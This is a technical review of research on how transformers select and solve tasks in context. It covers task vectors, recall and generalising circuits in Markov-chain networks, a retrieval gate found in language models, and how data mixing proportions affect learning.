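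In the four-basis network, that point came after the first phase, in which the network had already learned a general form of regression that estimated weights from examples without separating the bases. The more specialised four-weight regression emerged together with selection. It could be a new solver for each basis or the old solver restricted to four positions.

Han and colleagues removed attention heads from the trained network one at a time and found that different heads mattered for different bases. This suggests that the solvers are at least partly separate, since a single solver that received the basis from a shared selector would more likely use the same heads for every basis.

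### Equal difficulty, different timing

The four bases are equally common and equally hard, and the numbering of the positions is arbitrary, so none of these factors can explain why the network learned basis 1 first. Random differences in the starting weights or in the order of the training data most likely gave it a small lead.

Three repeats with other random seeds support this explanation. In two of them, one basis again had a loss curve unlike the rest. In the third, the losses for all four bases fell together. The staggered order is therefore common but does not always occur, and a single run could easily give the wrong impression about whether families share a selector.

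With six bases in 24 positions, the network recognised one basis after about 100 epochs and another after about 200. It didn't distinguish the remaining four until about epoch 300. Han and colleagues suggest that more families make learning harder. But this mixture also had longer inputs and a smaller share of sequences for each basis, so the number of families may not be the main cause.

### Families that stay merged

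Han and colleagues also tested eight overlapping bases, four using one half of the 16 positions and four using the other half. At about epoch 5, the loss fell steeply for all eight, and the activations separated into two clusters, one for each half. Within each cluster, the activations for the four bases stayed mixed, and the bases had the same loss curve. They trained this network for only 50 epochs, compared with 300 for the one with six bases, so the overlapping bases might have separated with more training.

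In another mixture, the families differed in the type of function. The network learned linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression but failed at quadratic regression. According to the paper's main text, the activations for the different families overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads affected the three learned families in similar ways. The researchers suggest that one algorithm, close to ordinary linear regression, can solve all three, so distinguishing between them would be of little use to the network.

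This part of the evidence is less secure. An appendix to the same paper reports clear separation between the regression families and lists them as linear, cubic and sinusoidal. Removing any one head also had little effect in this mixture, so similar results across families are only weak evidence that the families use the same heads.

Overlapping activations also do not show that a network has failed to select a family. Panwar and colleagues' transformer adapted its predictions to ordinary and sparse regression. A network could adapt this way gradually as evidence accumulates, without forming a distinct cluster of activations for each family.

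### Clusters without a selector

Solving the tasks could produce separate clusters even if the network has no separate selector. Suppose a network estimates all 16 weights without identifying the basis. On prompts from basis 1, its estimates are close to zero everywhere except in the first four positions. On prompts from the other bases, the nonzero estimates are in other positions. The activations would therefore tend to group by basis, and a probe could read the basis from them.

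The patching results count against the simplest version of this account. Positive and negative weights are equally common, so a basis's average weight estimate is about zero, and adding it to another prompt should have almost no effect. Since the patches changed the error, the activations must contain something other than a plain copy of the weights. This could still be a by-product of the regression, such as the sizes of the weights without their signs, which would not cancel out in the average.

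*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector in a language model is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Inserting one would then be like giving the network a condensed example, and later layers might still have to work out the task from it. This probably isn't true of every task vector, since Gibson and colleagues found that the task vectors in their Markov-chain networks encoded which chain was active rather than the frequencies of symbol pairs.

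### Conditions for a compact task vector

Task selection may also be spread across a network, with no single activation containing the task. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks to study when this happens. They took the activation at an example's output and inserted it into a run on a prompt that contained only a query. If the network then answers correctly, that one activation must contain enough information to identify the task.

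In a three-layer network trained on linear functions of six numbers, the squared error in this test was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The network did somewhat better with the full prompt. Yang and colleagues had to average the activation over 50 prompts from the same task to reach an error of about 0.25. With an activation from a single prompt, the network did no better than random, so the task information was present but noisy.

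Whether a task vector appeared depended on choices that had little to do with the tasks themselves. It appeared when each output came directly after its input, but not when a separator came between them. It was clearest in fairly shallow networks and fainter in deeper ones. In some networks, it was strongest after about four examples and weaker with longer prompts.

In regression, wider networks had weaker task vectors, possibly because they could calculate the answer directly from all the examples. But in a mixture of nine arithmetic rules of the form ax + b, modulo 1000, wider networks had clearer task vectors. This supports the idea that networks are more likely to store tasks separately when the tasks come from a short, fixed list.

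The researchers then changed the training loss to encourage a task vector at a chosen layer. At each step, they inserted an activation from that layer into a run on a query-only prompt and added the resulting error to the usual loss. In eight-layer networks, ordinary training gave almost random performance on query-only prompts. With the extra term, performance was close to that on full prompts, unless the chosen layer was one of the earliest.

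On ordinary prompts, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate. A network can therefore select and solve tasks well without a compact task vector, and it may already have learned to select tasks at a checkpoint where no such vector is found. The extra term helped with some unfamiliar prompts, however. In the arithmetic mixture, for example, networks with the extra term did better when the active rule changed partway through the prompt.

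### Blending stored tasks

Yan and colleagues trained on short lists of tasks, where task vectors are easier to find, and gave them an exact definition. The task vector θₖ is the average activation on long sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. At any point in a sequence, the activation h should then be close to

h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖ θₖ + ν

Here μ is the overall average and ν depends only on the current symbol. The weights βₖ are never negative and add up to 1. If the network follows the Bayes mixture predictor internally, each βₖ should equal the posterior probability of task k.

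In the mixtures of three tasks, the measured weights closely followed these probabilities. When Yan and colleagues substituted random weights, the output moved towards the blend defined by those weights. They measured the output's distance from that blend with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the Markov-chain network, the substitution reduced the average divergence from 0.23 to 0.06.

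Several comparisons make this result more convincing:

- Predicting from only the most heavily weighted task would give a divergence of 0.09.
- Swapping two of the task vectors gave 0.14.
- Using random vectors of the same length gave 0.22.

The network therefore blends the tasks instead of choosing one, and each vector represents a particular task. The researchers predicted how a patch would change the output, and the output moved towards their prediction, which is stronger evidence than a rise in error alone.

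The arrangement looks much like a selector that passes graded probabilities to a later solver. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer blocks can turn such an activation into a close approximation of the ideal prediction. This shows that the two-part design is possible, but not that the trained network's later layers work this way.

### A separate route for unseen tasks

Yan and colleagues next trained networks on mixtures in which three frequent tasks supplied 90% of the sequences and a pool of up to 1,024 rare tasks supplied the rest. All the tasks in a mixture were of the same kind, such as Markov chains with six symbols. The researchers then tested each network on new tasks of that kind.

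When there were few rare tasks, the networks predicted new sequences as if they came from one of the stored tasks, but when there were many, they relied on statistics of the current sequence. Using these statistics made them better at predicting sequences from new tasks. In the Markov-chain mixture, the relevant statistic is how often each symbol has followed the current one. Networks trained on a larger number of rare tasks switched to using these statistics earlier in training.

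Adding rare tasks to the pool also leaves less data for each. To separate the two effects, Yan and colleagues kept each rare task's share of the data constant as they added more. The network then continued to rely on stored tasks even with 256 rare tasks, the most they could test this way. The shift away from stored tasks therefore comes mainly from having little data per task. The number of rare tasks needed to cause the shift grew with network width, from about 32 at a width of 32 to nearly 400 at a width of 512.

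In networks trained on many rare tasks, both methods were present but used different directions in the activations. One set of directions consists of the task vectors for the three frequent tasks. The researchers found the other set by searching for directions whose removal most harmed predictions on rare tasks. They then suppressed each set in the middle layers and measured how much of the improvement from reading the context disappeared. A value above 100% means the loss was higher than before the network had any context.

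| Mixture | Task vectors suppressed: frequent tasks | Task vectors suppressed: unseen tasks | Other directions suppressed: frequent tasks | Other directions suppressed: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions instead removed only about 3% of the improvement on unseen tasks. The percentages probably overstate the effect of just removing the directions, because the researchers subtracted up to 2.5 times the component along them. Even so, each intervention had a large effect on one group of tasks and a small one on the other.

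The two sets of directions were nearly at right angles, but this means little on its own because random directions in a 128-dimensional space are too. Yan and colleagues therefore measured the overlap at a series of checkpoints of a Markov-chain network, on a scale where 1 means that one set lies entirely within the other. Two random directions would have an overlap of about 0.016 with the task vectors.

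Up to about step 3,000, the directions that mattered most for unseen tasks had an overlap of 0.08 to 0.14. The overlap then fell to between 0.014 and 0.026, around the level expected by chance, as the network learned to predict unseen tasks. The separation was therefore a result of training. These measurements are better evidence about timing than a few widely spaced plots, but they do not establish which change caused the other.

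The separation was also incomplete. In the first two layers, the directions still overlapped much more than random ones would, and in the last layer, suppressing either set had less selective effects. On unseen tasks, the part of the activation that lay along the task vectors still contained information about the active task. The network apparently also represented which frequent tasks the new one resembled.

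Within one task family, these networks therefore have partly separate mechanisms for recognising stored tasks and adapting to new ones. But the experiments did not test whether several families share a selector, and they do not show what determines how much each mechanism contributes to a prediction.

Yan and colleagues also found a case in which a transformer reached nearly the lowest possible loss without its activations settling into one vector per task. Each task was a different string of 20 balanced brackets hidden among random symbols. The number of brackets still open, a natural summary of the evidence, left 58% to 84% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full list of brackets so far left only about 3%. The network kept the evidence instead of reducing it to a compact code for the active task, so searching for task vectors would not reveal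 how it predicts the next bracket.

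## Circuits traced during training, and when a separate gate forms

Some components have to write a task vector and others have to read it, and a selector is easier to identify when researchers can trace both. Gibson and colleagues did this in two-layer transformers and followed the circuits across checkpoints.

Before training, they drew K random Markov chains on ten symbols and kept them fixed. Each training sequence contained 256 symbols from one of these chains, without a label identifying the chain. They trained separate networks with K ranging from 8 to 1,024, for a million steps each. All the chains belong to one task family, so the experiment is about selecting a task within a family, not between families.

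### Four ways to predict the next symbol

A network can use one-point statistics (how often each symbol occurs) or two-point statistics (how often each symbol follows another). It can use either kind in a generalising strategy, which predicts directly from the counts in the current sequence, or in a recall strategy, which uses the counts to work out which known chain is active and then applies the transition probabilities stored for that chain.

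A small example separates the four combinations. Suppose there are two known chains on the symbols a and b. One repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9, and the other switches symbols with probability 0.9. The sequence so far is a, a, a, b, b.

| Strategy | Evidence | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalising | How often b has occurred | 0.43 |
| Two-point generalising | How often b has followed b | 0.67 |
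| One-point recall | Which chain fits the symbol frequencies | 0.50 |
| Two-point recall | Which chain fits the transitions | 0.89 |

The generalising strategies add one to every count, which prevents extreme predictions from small samples. One-point recall can't tell the two chains apart here because both produce a and b equally often. The transitions can, because three repeats and one switch are 81 times as probable under the repeating chain as under the other. Only the two recall strategies involve task selection.

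Random chains on ten symbols usually differ in their symbol frequencies, so one-point recall works in the experiment, but it needs long sequences. With 128 chains, ideal two-point recall comes close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, and one-point recall after about 1,000. Two-point generalising takes about 10,000 symbols to match two-point recall, because it has to estimate a table of probabilities instead of picking one from a list.

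### The recall circuit

Gibson and colleagues traced two-point recall to four steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous symbol to each position, which then holds a pair of neighbouring symbols.
2. The first MLP block turns each pair into a code, λ.
3. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the codes. The result is the task vector, φ.
4. The second MLP block combines the task vector with the current symbol and produces the active chain's probabilities for the next symbol.

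After n symbols, the task vector and the prediction are approximately

φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

where ψ stands for the second MLP block.

For the two chains on a and b, the code could be a single number, +1 for a repeat and −1 for a switch. Its average would approach 0.8 for the repeating chain and −0.8 for the switching chain. In the sequence a, a, a, b, b, the four codes add up to 2. Each repeat multiplies the odds on the repeating chain by nine and each switch divides them by nine, so a total of 2 gives odds of 9² = 81 to 1 in favor of the repeating chain.

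The circuit needs an MLP block before the averaging step because the code has to depend on the pair as a whole. If the code were a number for the first symbol plus a number for the second, averaging would reduce it to symbol frequencies and lose the transitions.

The recall circuit is close to the design with a separate selector. The first three steps produce one signal that serves every chain, and the fourth step uses it to look up an answer. However, a single MLP block holds the probabilities for all the chains, so the selector does not switch between separate solvers.

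Two-point generalising uses a different circuit, a variant of the induction head that never identifies the chain. Its first attention layer also copies the previous symbol. Its second layer attends only to positions where that copied symbol matches the current one, and averages the symbols there.

### Removing connections and swapping task vectors

To find these circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the information passing along each connection in turn with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the most important connections, then replaced all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit worked alone. After small adjustments, each circuit kept much of the full network's performance. Removing any of its connections made the predictions worse, and restoring one that had been left out improved them little.

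Such tests show which connections a network depends on at one checkpoint. The researchers traced both recall circuits in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the two-point recall circuit performed poorly on its own, and recovering the network's performance took many more connections. The four steps therefore describe the simplest networks well but the others only roughly.

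When the task vector from one sequence was patched into another, the network's predictions matched those of an ideal predictor that used the chain from the first sequence and the current symbol from the second. In the example with two chains, a vector from the repeating chain would make the network predict another a after an a, and another b after a b.

The patch also worked with 64 and 128 chains, even though the simple circuit was incomplete in those cases. So patching can show that later layers take the chain's identity from the vector without showing everything that went into the vector.

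The researchers also estimated how much information the task vector carries about the active chain. The estimate rose during training towards log₂ K bits, the amount needed to identify one of K equally likely chains. They calculated it from the codes that the first MLP block gives to each pair of symbols, assuming sequences of 128 symbols and normally distributed variation. The estimate therefore measures the selector's improvement but not the decoder's ability to use the signal. They left out the networks with 64 chains, for which the estimate fell late in training, a drop probably caused by the estimation method.

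### When selection appears

At each checkpoint, Gibson and colleagues measured how strongly the first attention layer focused on the previous symbol, and whether the second layer attended to matches or spread its attention widely. These measurements and the network's predictions showed the order in which the strategies appeared.

| Number of chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | One-point generalising, one-point recall, two-point recall |
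| About 94 to 7,000 | One-point generalising, two-point generalising, two-point recall |
| Above about 7,000 | One-point generalising, two-point generalising |

In every case, the network could make useful predictions before it could identify the chain. The early solver works from counts, whereas the later selector looks up stored probabilities. The network has to learn those probabilities too, so it does not simply learn its solvers and then learn to choose between them.

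The change from one-point to two-point recall was gradual. In their ideal forms, the two strategies use the same stored probabilities and differ only in the evidence they use to identify the chain, so the network seems to get better at identifying the chain once it has stored the probabilities. The network also reorganised somewhat. During one-point recall, patching the output of the first attention layer switched the chain, but during two-point recall the patch that worked was in the second layer.

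Two-point generalising, by contrast, appeared abruptly. In this circuit, the first layer copies the previous symbol and the second layer finds matches, and neither step helps without the other. In a simplified model, weak statistical regularities slowly strengthened both kinds of attention. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it visited two steps earlier, which favours attention to the previous position. Once both kinds of attention were strong enough, the loss fell steeply.

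The time of this jump did not depend on the number of chains, as long as there were enough for it to happen. Memorising takes longer with more chains, so the outcome depends on which strategy develops first. To test this, the researchers slowed the growth of attention to the previous symbol, which two-point generalising needs and one-point recall does not. This roughly doubled the threshold of about 94 chains. Speeding up recall by supplying the chain's identity had raised it even more.

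Near the threshold, chance can determine whether selection or general prediction comes first. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds. Some developed the general solver early, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. A single run near the threshold could therefore be misleading.

Above the threshold, the general solver was temporary because recall eventually reached a lower loss on the training chains. As recall took over, the network became worse at predicting new chains. But the networks that Yan and colleagues trained on a few frequent tasks and many rare ones kept both methods. In the Markov-chain experiment, every chain was equally common, so no separate group of rare tasks kept the general solver useful.

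The upper limit of 7,000 chains is an extrapolation from how long the takeover lasted in smaller mixtures. A second method, based on the fraction of chains the networks had memorised, gave about 5,000. In a reduced model of the recall circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the limit tenfold, while the depth of the encoder hardly mattered. Recall therefore seems to be limited by the network's ability to store and look up tables rather than by its ability to tell the chains apart.

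When the researchers trained the reduced model on enough chains and made its task vector wide enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities, it predicted new chains almost as well as ideal two-point generalising. The same steps of encoding, averaging and decoding can therefore act as a general solver, so the wiring alone doesn't show that a network selects from a list of stored tasks. Telling the two apart requires testing what the vector encodes.

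### Selecting where to look

In the recall circuit, every chain has its own transition probabilities. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, studied a mixture in which all the tasks share one set of probabilities. The next symbol depends on the symbol k places before it, and this distance, called the lag, varies from sequence to sequence. The network only has to find the lag.

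Suppose the repeating chain, with possible lags of 1 and 2, produces the sequence a, b, a, b, a. Every step would be an improbable switch if the lag were 1, whereas a lag of 2 means each symbol from the third onwards repeats the one two places back. Lag 2 is therefore much more likely, and the next symbol is probably b.

D'Angelo and colleagues worked out by hand how a three-layer transformer without MLP blocks could solve this task:

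1. The first layer scores every possible lag at each position. The score is the probability of the transition that the lag implies, divided by the total for all the lags. In the example, lag 1 scores 0.1 and lag 2 scores 0.9.
2. The second layer gathers these scores from the whole sequence.
3. The third layer adds up the scores for each lag and copies the symbol that the best lag points to. The output layer then converts this symbol into probabilities for the next one.

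Networks trained from scratch performed as well as this design. The attention patterns in their first and third layers were nearly identical to the design's, and those in the second layer were similar. Two-layer networks could not solve the task with any combination of attention heads that the researchers tried, and adding a fourth layer did not improve on three.

This is a clear example of a selector that serves a shared solver, because the output layer applies the same transition probabilities to the copied symbol whatever the lag. The selector also uses those probabilities to score the lags, so the network stores them twice, in the first layer and in the output layer. The rotation task of Dalal and colleagues raised the same possibility, that a selector might need its own copy of the information the solver uses.

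The third layer usually put almost all of its attention on one symbol. The network mostly used only the best lag, whereas the ideal predictor spreads its prediction across lags. The difference is small for long sequences, where the evidence for one lag is overwhelming. With only two possible lags, the trained networks came closer to the ideal predictor's output on short sequences.

The evidence for this circuit comes from the accuracy and attention patterns of fully trained networks. A matching attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but it is weaker evidence than a patch that makes the network switch to a different lag. Fully trained networks also cannot show whether scoring the lags or copying the right symbol developed first.

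### A gate in language models

All these circuits base their predictions on the context. A network may also need to control whether it uses the context at all, and a gate can do this by switching the lookup on or off. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found such a gate in language models and then trained small transformers to see when one forms.

The prompts pair sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, attention heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the classes of the examples and copy the matching label.

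These heads work much better if a label in the prompt has appeared more than once. With one example per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 96% for six examples per class. When no label repeats, the heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy little. A single direction in the activations indicates that a label has repeated. Adding this direction to the activations for a prompt without repeated labels shifted attention from the first token towards the matching labels.

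Gao and Gao measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable other label in the prompt. At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as that other label.

The lookup also shows that removing components one at a time can miss most of a mechanism. Removing the most important of these reading heads lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

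### Training with and without a reason for a gate

The small transformers had four layers and 3.4 million parameters. Their vocabulary contained 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. Each sentence had three words that shared exactly one class. Each prompt had two to six labelled sentences and a final unlabelled one. The labels came from a list of 32 and changed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not memorise which label went with which class.

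Gao and Gao first used two training distributions. One contained only prompts with repeated labels, and the other was an even mixture of prompts with and without them. In both, the correct answer was always the label of the example whose class matched the final sentence. In a third distribution, half of the prompts had repeated labels and followed the same rule. In the other half, no label repeated and the correct answer was a random label that did not occur in the examples, so retrieving a label from the prompt was always wrong.

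| | Retrieval always correct (first two distributions) | Retrieval wrong when no label repeats (third distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that learned the task | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Margin when labels repeat | 8.8 to 10.7 nats | 8.7 to 9.1 nats |
| Margin when no label repeats | 8.8 to 10.7 nats | 1.8 to 2.3 nats |
| Accuracy of detecting repetition from the activations | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

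For the detection test in the last row, the researchers classified new prompts using the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. Chance is 0.5, so the six networks in the first column had no usable signal of this kind, while the four that learned the task in the second column did.

A rough calculation shows why the training data mattered so much. Suppose a prompt without repeated labels has four examples, which leaves 28 unused labels. A network that treats both kinds of prompt alike does best by giving half of its probability to the matching label and spreading the rest over the unused ones, for an average loss of about 2.36 nats. A network with a perfect gate can give all its probability to the matching label when labels repeat and spread it over the unused labels when they don't, which lowers the average loss to 1.67 nats.

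The gate therefore reduces the loss by about 0.69 nats per prompt under the third distribution. It can't reduce the loss under the first two, because retrieval always gives the right answer and weakening it could only increase the loss. Training on those two therefore doesn't favor a gate, even though half of the prompts in the mixed distribution differ in the feature that the gate would detect.

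Kim and colleagues' networks also recognised the active family early when trained on a mixture where doing so improved the predictions. The gate experiment adds a comparison that changes only how much telling the prompts apart improves the predictions, while the network, the solver and the kinds of prompt stay much the same.

### How strong the evidence for the gate is

Gao and Gao also tested whether the direction that signals repetition affects the answers. They pushed the activations along it by the average distance between the two kinds of prompt, and compared the result with a push of the same size in a random direction. The table gives the margins in nats for the four networks, with those for random pushes in brackets.

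| Network | Labels repeat: before | After a push towards "no repeats" | No label repeats: before | After a push towards "repeats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 | 1.8 (1.5) |
| B | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 2.3 | 8.0 (1.8) |
| C | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 2.0 | 4.0 (0.9) |
| D | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.0 | 2.9 (1.9) |

In network B, the push switched retrieval both off and on. It switched retrieval off in A and partly on in C. In D, which the researchers had trained for only half as long, it had little more effect than a random push, whichever way it was applied. All four networks respond to repetition, but the evidence that this direction controls the response is good for A, B and C and weak for D. Even in the first three, the direction is probably only part of the signal.

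The margin is also an imperfect measure of whether the gate is closed, because it compares the labels in the prompt only with one another. A network could give all of them a tiny probability, as the third distribution requires when no label repeats, and still have a positive margin because the matching label's probability is slightly higher.

The sample is small, but a gate formed in all four penalised networks and in none of the six others. If the training distribution made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 210. This comparison leaves out the fifth penalised network, which never learned the task. Results from ten networks of one size, trained on one synthetic task, are still weak evidence about how strong the penalty has to be, or whether larger networks might develop a gate without one.

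The results show that retrieval can exist without this gate. In the networks with a gate, exchanging the stored information about an example still changed the answer by about 9 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer did most of the reading, as in the networks without one. The gate seems to be an addition to the same retrieval mechanism. Gao and Gao also set the weights of a three-layer network by hand to give it a separate repeat detector, gate and readers, and it behaved as intended. This confirms that these parts are sufficient, but only the trained networks show that gradient descent can find such an arrangement.

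In the third distribution, the two kinds of prompt amount to two task families, one where the answer is the matching label and one where it is any unused label. The gate is therefore a simple form of selection between families. Its cue is much easier to pick up than the difference between linear and quadratic functions, for example, because the network only has to detect whether a label has occurred before.

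The comparison uses finished networks trained on different data, so it doesn't show when the gate develops relative to label retrieval. A network might first learn to retrieve labels in every prompt and add the gate later, or it might develop both over the same few thousand steps. Measuring the margin for each kind of prompt at checkpoints around the jump in performance would distinguish these cases.

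## Experiments that change the mixing proportions

A network may do badly on a task family that supplies only a small share of its training data for three reasons:

- **Speed:** it has not yet trained for long enough to learn a solver for the family.
- **Prior expectation:** it has a solver, but gives the family such a low probability at the start of a prompt that it needs many examples before it uses the solver.
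- **Capacity:** it will never learn a solver, because using its limited capacity on other data lowers the loss more.

### Learning time and prior odds

In the simplest models of training, a family with a tenth of the data takes ten times as long to learn. But Kim and colleagues found that families supplying only an eighth of the sequences each could leave the plateau early. For inputs drawn from a list of features, one common and the rest rare, *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023) proves that gradient descent brings the error close to zero for the common feature first and for the rare ones much later. The final accuracy is the same for both.

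The effect on prior expectation is easiest to see in the Bayes mixture predictor. Suppose one family supplies 95% of the sequences and another 5%. Before any examples, the odds are 19 to 1 against the rare family. Each example then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the example is under the rare family than under the common one. If that ratio is always 2, the odds in favour of the rare family after n examples are

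2ⁿ / 19

After four examples, the odds in favor of the rare family are 16 to 19, a probability of 0.46. The fifth example raises the probability to 0.63, making the rare family more likely than the common one. The probability passes 0.95 after nine examples, compared with five if the families had equal shares.

This delay grows slowly as the family becomes rarer. Cutting its share from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of examples needed to outweigh the prior from five to eight, while the same cut could make the solver take ten times as long to learn. Leaning towards the common family lowers the average loss on the training mixture, so the delay is not a fault. A selector is biased in a stronger sense if it favours the common family more than the training shares justify.

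The same reasoning applies to unusual tasks within a family. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compared task distributions with light and heavy tails. In a normal distribution, a task six standard deviations from the centre is about 66 million times less probable than one at the centre, and overcoming those odds takes 26 examples that each favour the unusual task by a factor of 2. In Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, a task six units from the centre is only 169 times less probable, and eight such examples are enough. Azizian and Hasan found that heavier tails help networks select tasks unlike those common in training, but make it harder to generalise from limited training data.

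### The cost of selecting a family

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) ran an early test of different mixing proportions in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers, the same size as those used by Garg and colleagues, on pairs of function families for a million steps with 1,024 prompts per step. One pair combined dense linear functions, which had 20 nonzero weights, with sparse ones, which had two.

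They scaled the outputs so that every family had the same variance. Otherwise, a family with larger outputs would contribute more to the squared error, much as if it made up a larger share of the training mixture. Panwar and colleagues found that either equalising the variance or sampling sparse functions more often let a network learn both dense and sparse regression.

With 16 examples in the prompt, the network that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on an even mixture was about as accurate on each family as a network trained on that family alone. Uneven mixtures gave nearly the same result unless a family's share was very small, and the slight differences shrank as the prompt grew. Results were similar for a mixture of linear functions and small neural networks. The researchers concluded that a network loses almost no accuracy by having to select a family, provided that family is well represented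 in training.

These families are unusually easy to tell apart, however, because the data contained no noise. Weights on any two of the 20 positions can fit two examples exactly. If the function is dense, the chance that any of the 190 possible pairs also fits a third example is zero, so three examples are in principle enough to identify the family, whatever the prior odds. A trained network may need more examples to find the matching pair, but the experiment is still a weak test of how it handles prior odds when the evidence is ambiguous.

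Wakayama and Suzuki later tested noisy mixtures, including one with three families of linear and nonlinear regression, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions. The transformer's error closely followed that of the Bayes mixture predictor. After a few examples, it approached the error of an ideal predictor told the family in advance, though noisier data required more examples. *Can Mamba In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* also reports that the Mamba architecture performs about as well on mixtures as on single tasks.

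In a shorter paper, *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* (2023), Tripuraneni, Doshi and Yadlowsky report that adding examples did not always reduce the error on task families that were rare in training. They also found that naming the family in the prompt reduced the error caused by having to infer it.

Error can rise and then fall as examples are added, even when the selector works correctly. Suppose 95% of training functions are straight lines through the origin and 5% are waves, and the test function is a wave. With no examples, the best prediction is zero. A single example always fits some line, so the ideal predictor mostly follows that line, which may be further from the wave than zero is. A second example that lies off the line rules out straight lines, and the error can fall again.

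### Functions outside the training families

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested functions that belonged to neither training family. For linear functions with about four nonzero weights, the network's predictions fell between those of the dense and sparse specialists. But when they tested a network trained on lines and waves with a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable when the line or the wave dominated and erratic otherwise.

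The network was similarly limited on rare tasks within a family. The waves had an average frequency of 1, and the researchers expected only about 100 of the billion training sequences to have a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network did well on moderately rare frequencies but failed on the most extreme ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether a different mixture could prevent the failure on sums. They trained two networks on four shared families of functions, the multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. Each network was also trained on a fifth family, which was multiples of sin 3x for one and combinations of sin x and sin 2x for the other.

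With 31 to 40 examples, the average squared error on six combinations that neither network had seen was 0.051 for the first network and 0.0017 for the second, so training on one kind of sum helped with others. The failure on sums seems to come from the training mixture rather than from a fixed limit of transformers. It was not caused by choosing the wrong known family, because neither family was the right answer.

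### When a network never learns the rare data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a network may learn almost nothing from part of its data if that part is below a certain share of the mixture. They mixed web text with synthetic biographies, each containing five facts about a person, such as birth city and employer, and tested whether models could complete sentences about these people.

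With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, but improved steadily once they made up more than 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. When the share was fixed and model size varied, accuracy similarly stayed near zero in small models and then rose above 60% over a narrow range of sizes, with lower shares requiring larger models.

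When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero even after the researchers trained it 16 times as long, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. At high shares, the training time needed to learn the biographies was roughly inversely proportional to their share of the data, but it grew much faster as the share fell below about 40%.

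To explain the thresholds, Gu and colleagues compare two uses for one more bit of a model's capacity. Suppose biographies supply a share r of the data and each fact accounts for a fraction p of the biographical data. Storing one bit of a fact lowers the total loss by rp. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + AM^(−α), one more bit for web text lowers the total loss by (1 − r)αAM^(−α−1). Storing facts is therefore the better use when

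rp > (1 − r)αAM^(−α−1)

All the facts have the same value of p, so they become worth storing at the same point, which produces the jump. Larger models gain less from extra capacity for web text, so their threshold is lower. The condition does not depend on training time. Below the threshold, a model that memorised the facts would have a higher total loss than one that used the same capacity for web text, so more training does not favour memorising them.

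Two experiments support this argument, although it assumes that training finds the best use of capacity. In one, Gu and colleagues discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies while keeping the biographies' total share of the training data fixed. Each remaining fact appeared twice as often, and the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. In the other, they gave biographies different frequencies and found that a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer, compared with the theory's prediction of 19 times.

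### From facts to task families

These thresholds may not apply to task families in the same way. Every biography contains new facts that take up capacity, and at a share of 20%, each of the 320,000 biographies made up less than a millionth of the training data. A family such as linear regression needs only one general solver, which is useful in every sequence from that family, so its threshold could be much lower. A long list of fixed tasks, each with its own table of answers, is more like the biographies.

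Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for a simple procedure, calculating the slope between two points. They added worked examples to a collection of mathematical web pages and mixed that collection with ordinary web text. Accuracy again jumped at a certain model size and a certain share of the collection in the mixture, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts. But the questions stated the task in words, as the biography questions did, so the models did not have to infer it from examples. The experiments are therefore evidence about missing solvers and do not test task selection.

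Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, extended the capacity argument to a mixture of 32 linear regression tasks. Their simple network had a shared layer that could represent N features and a separate output layer for each task. A feature's value is the task's share of the mixture multiplied by how much of the task's output variation depends on that feature. The best network keeps the N most valuable features.

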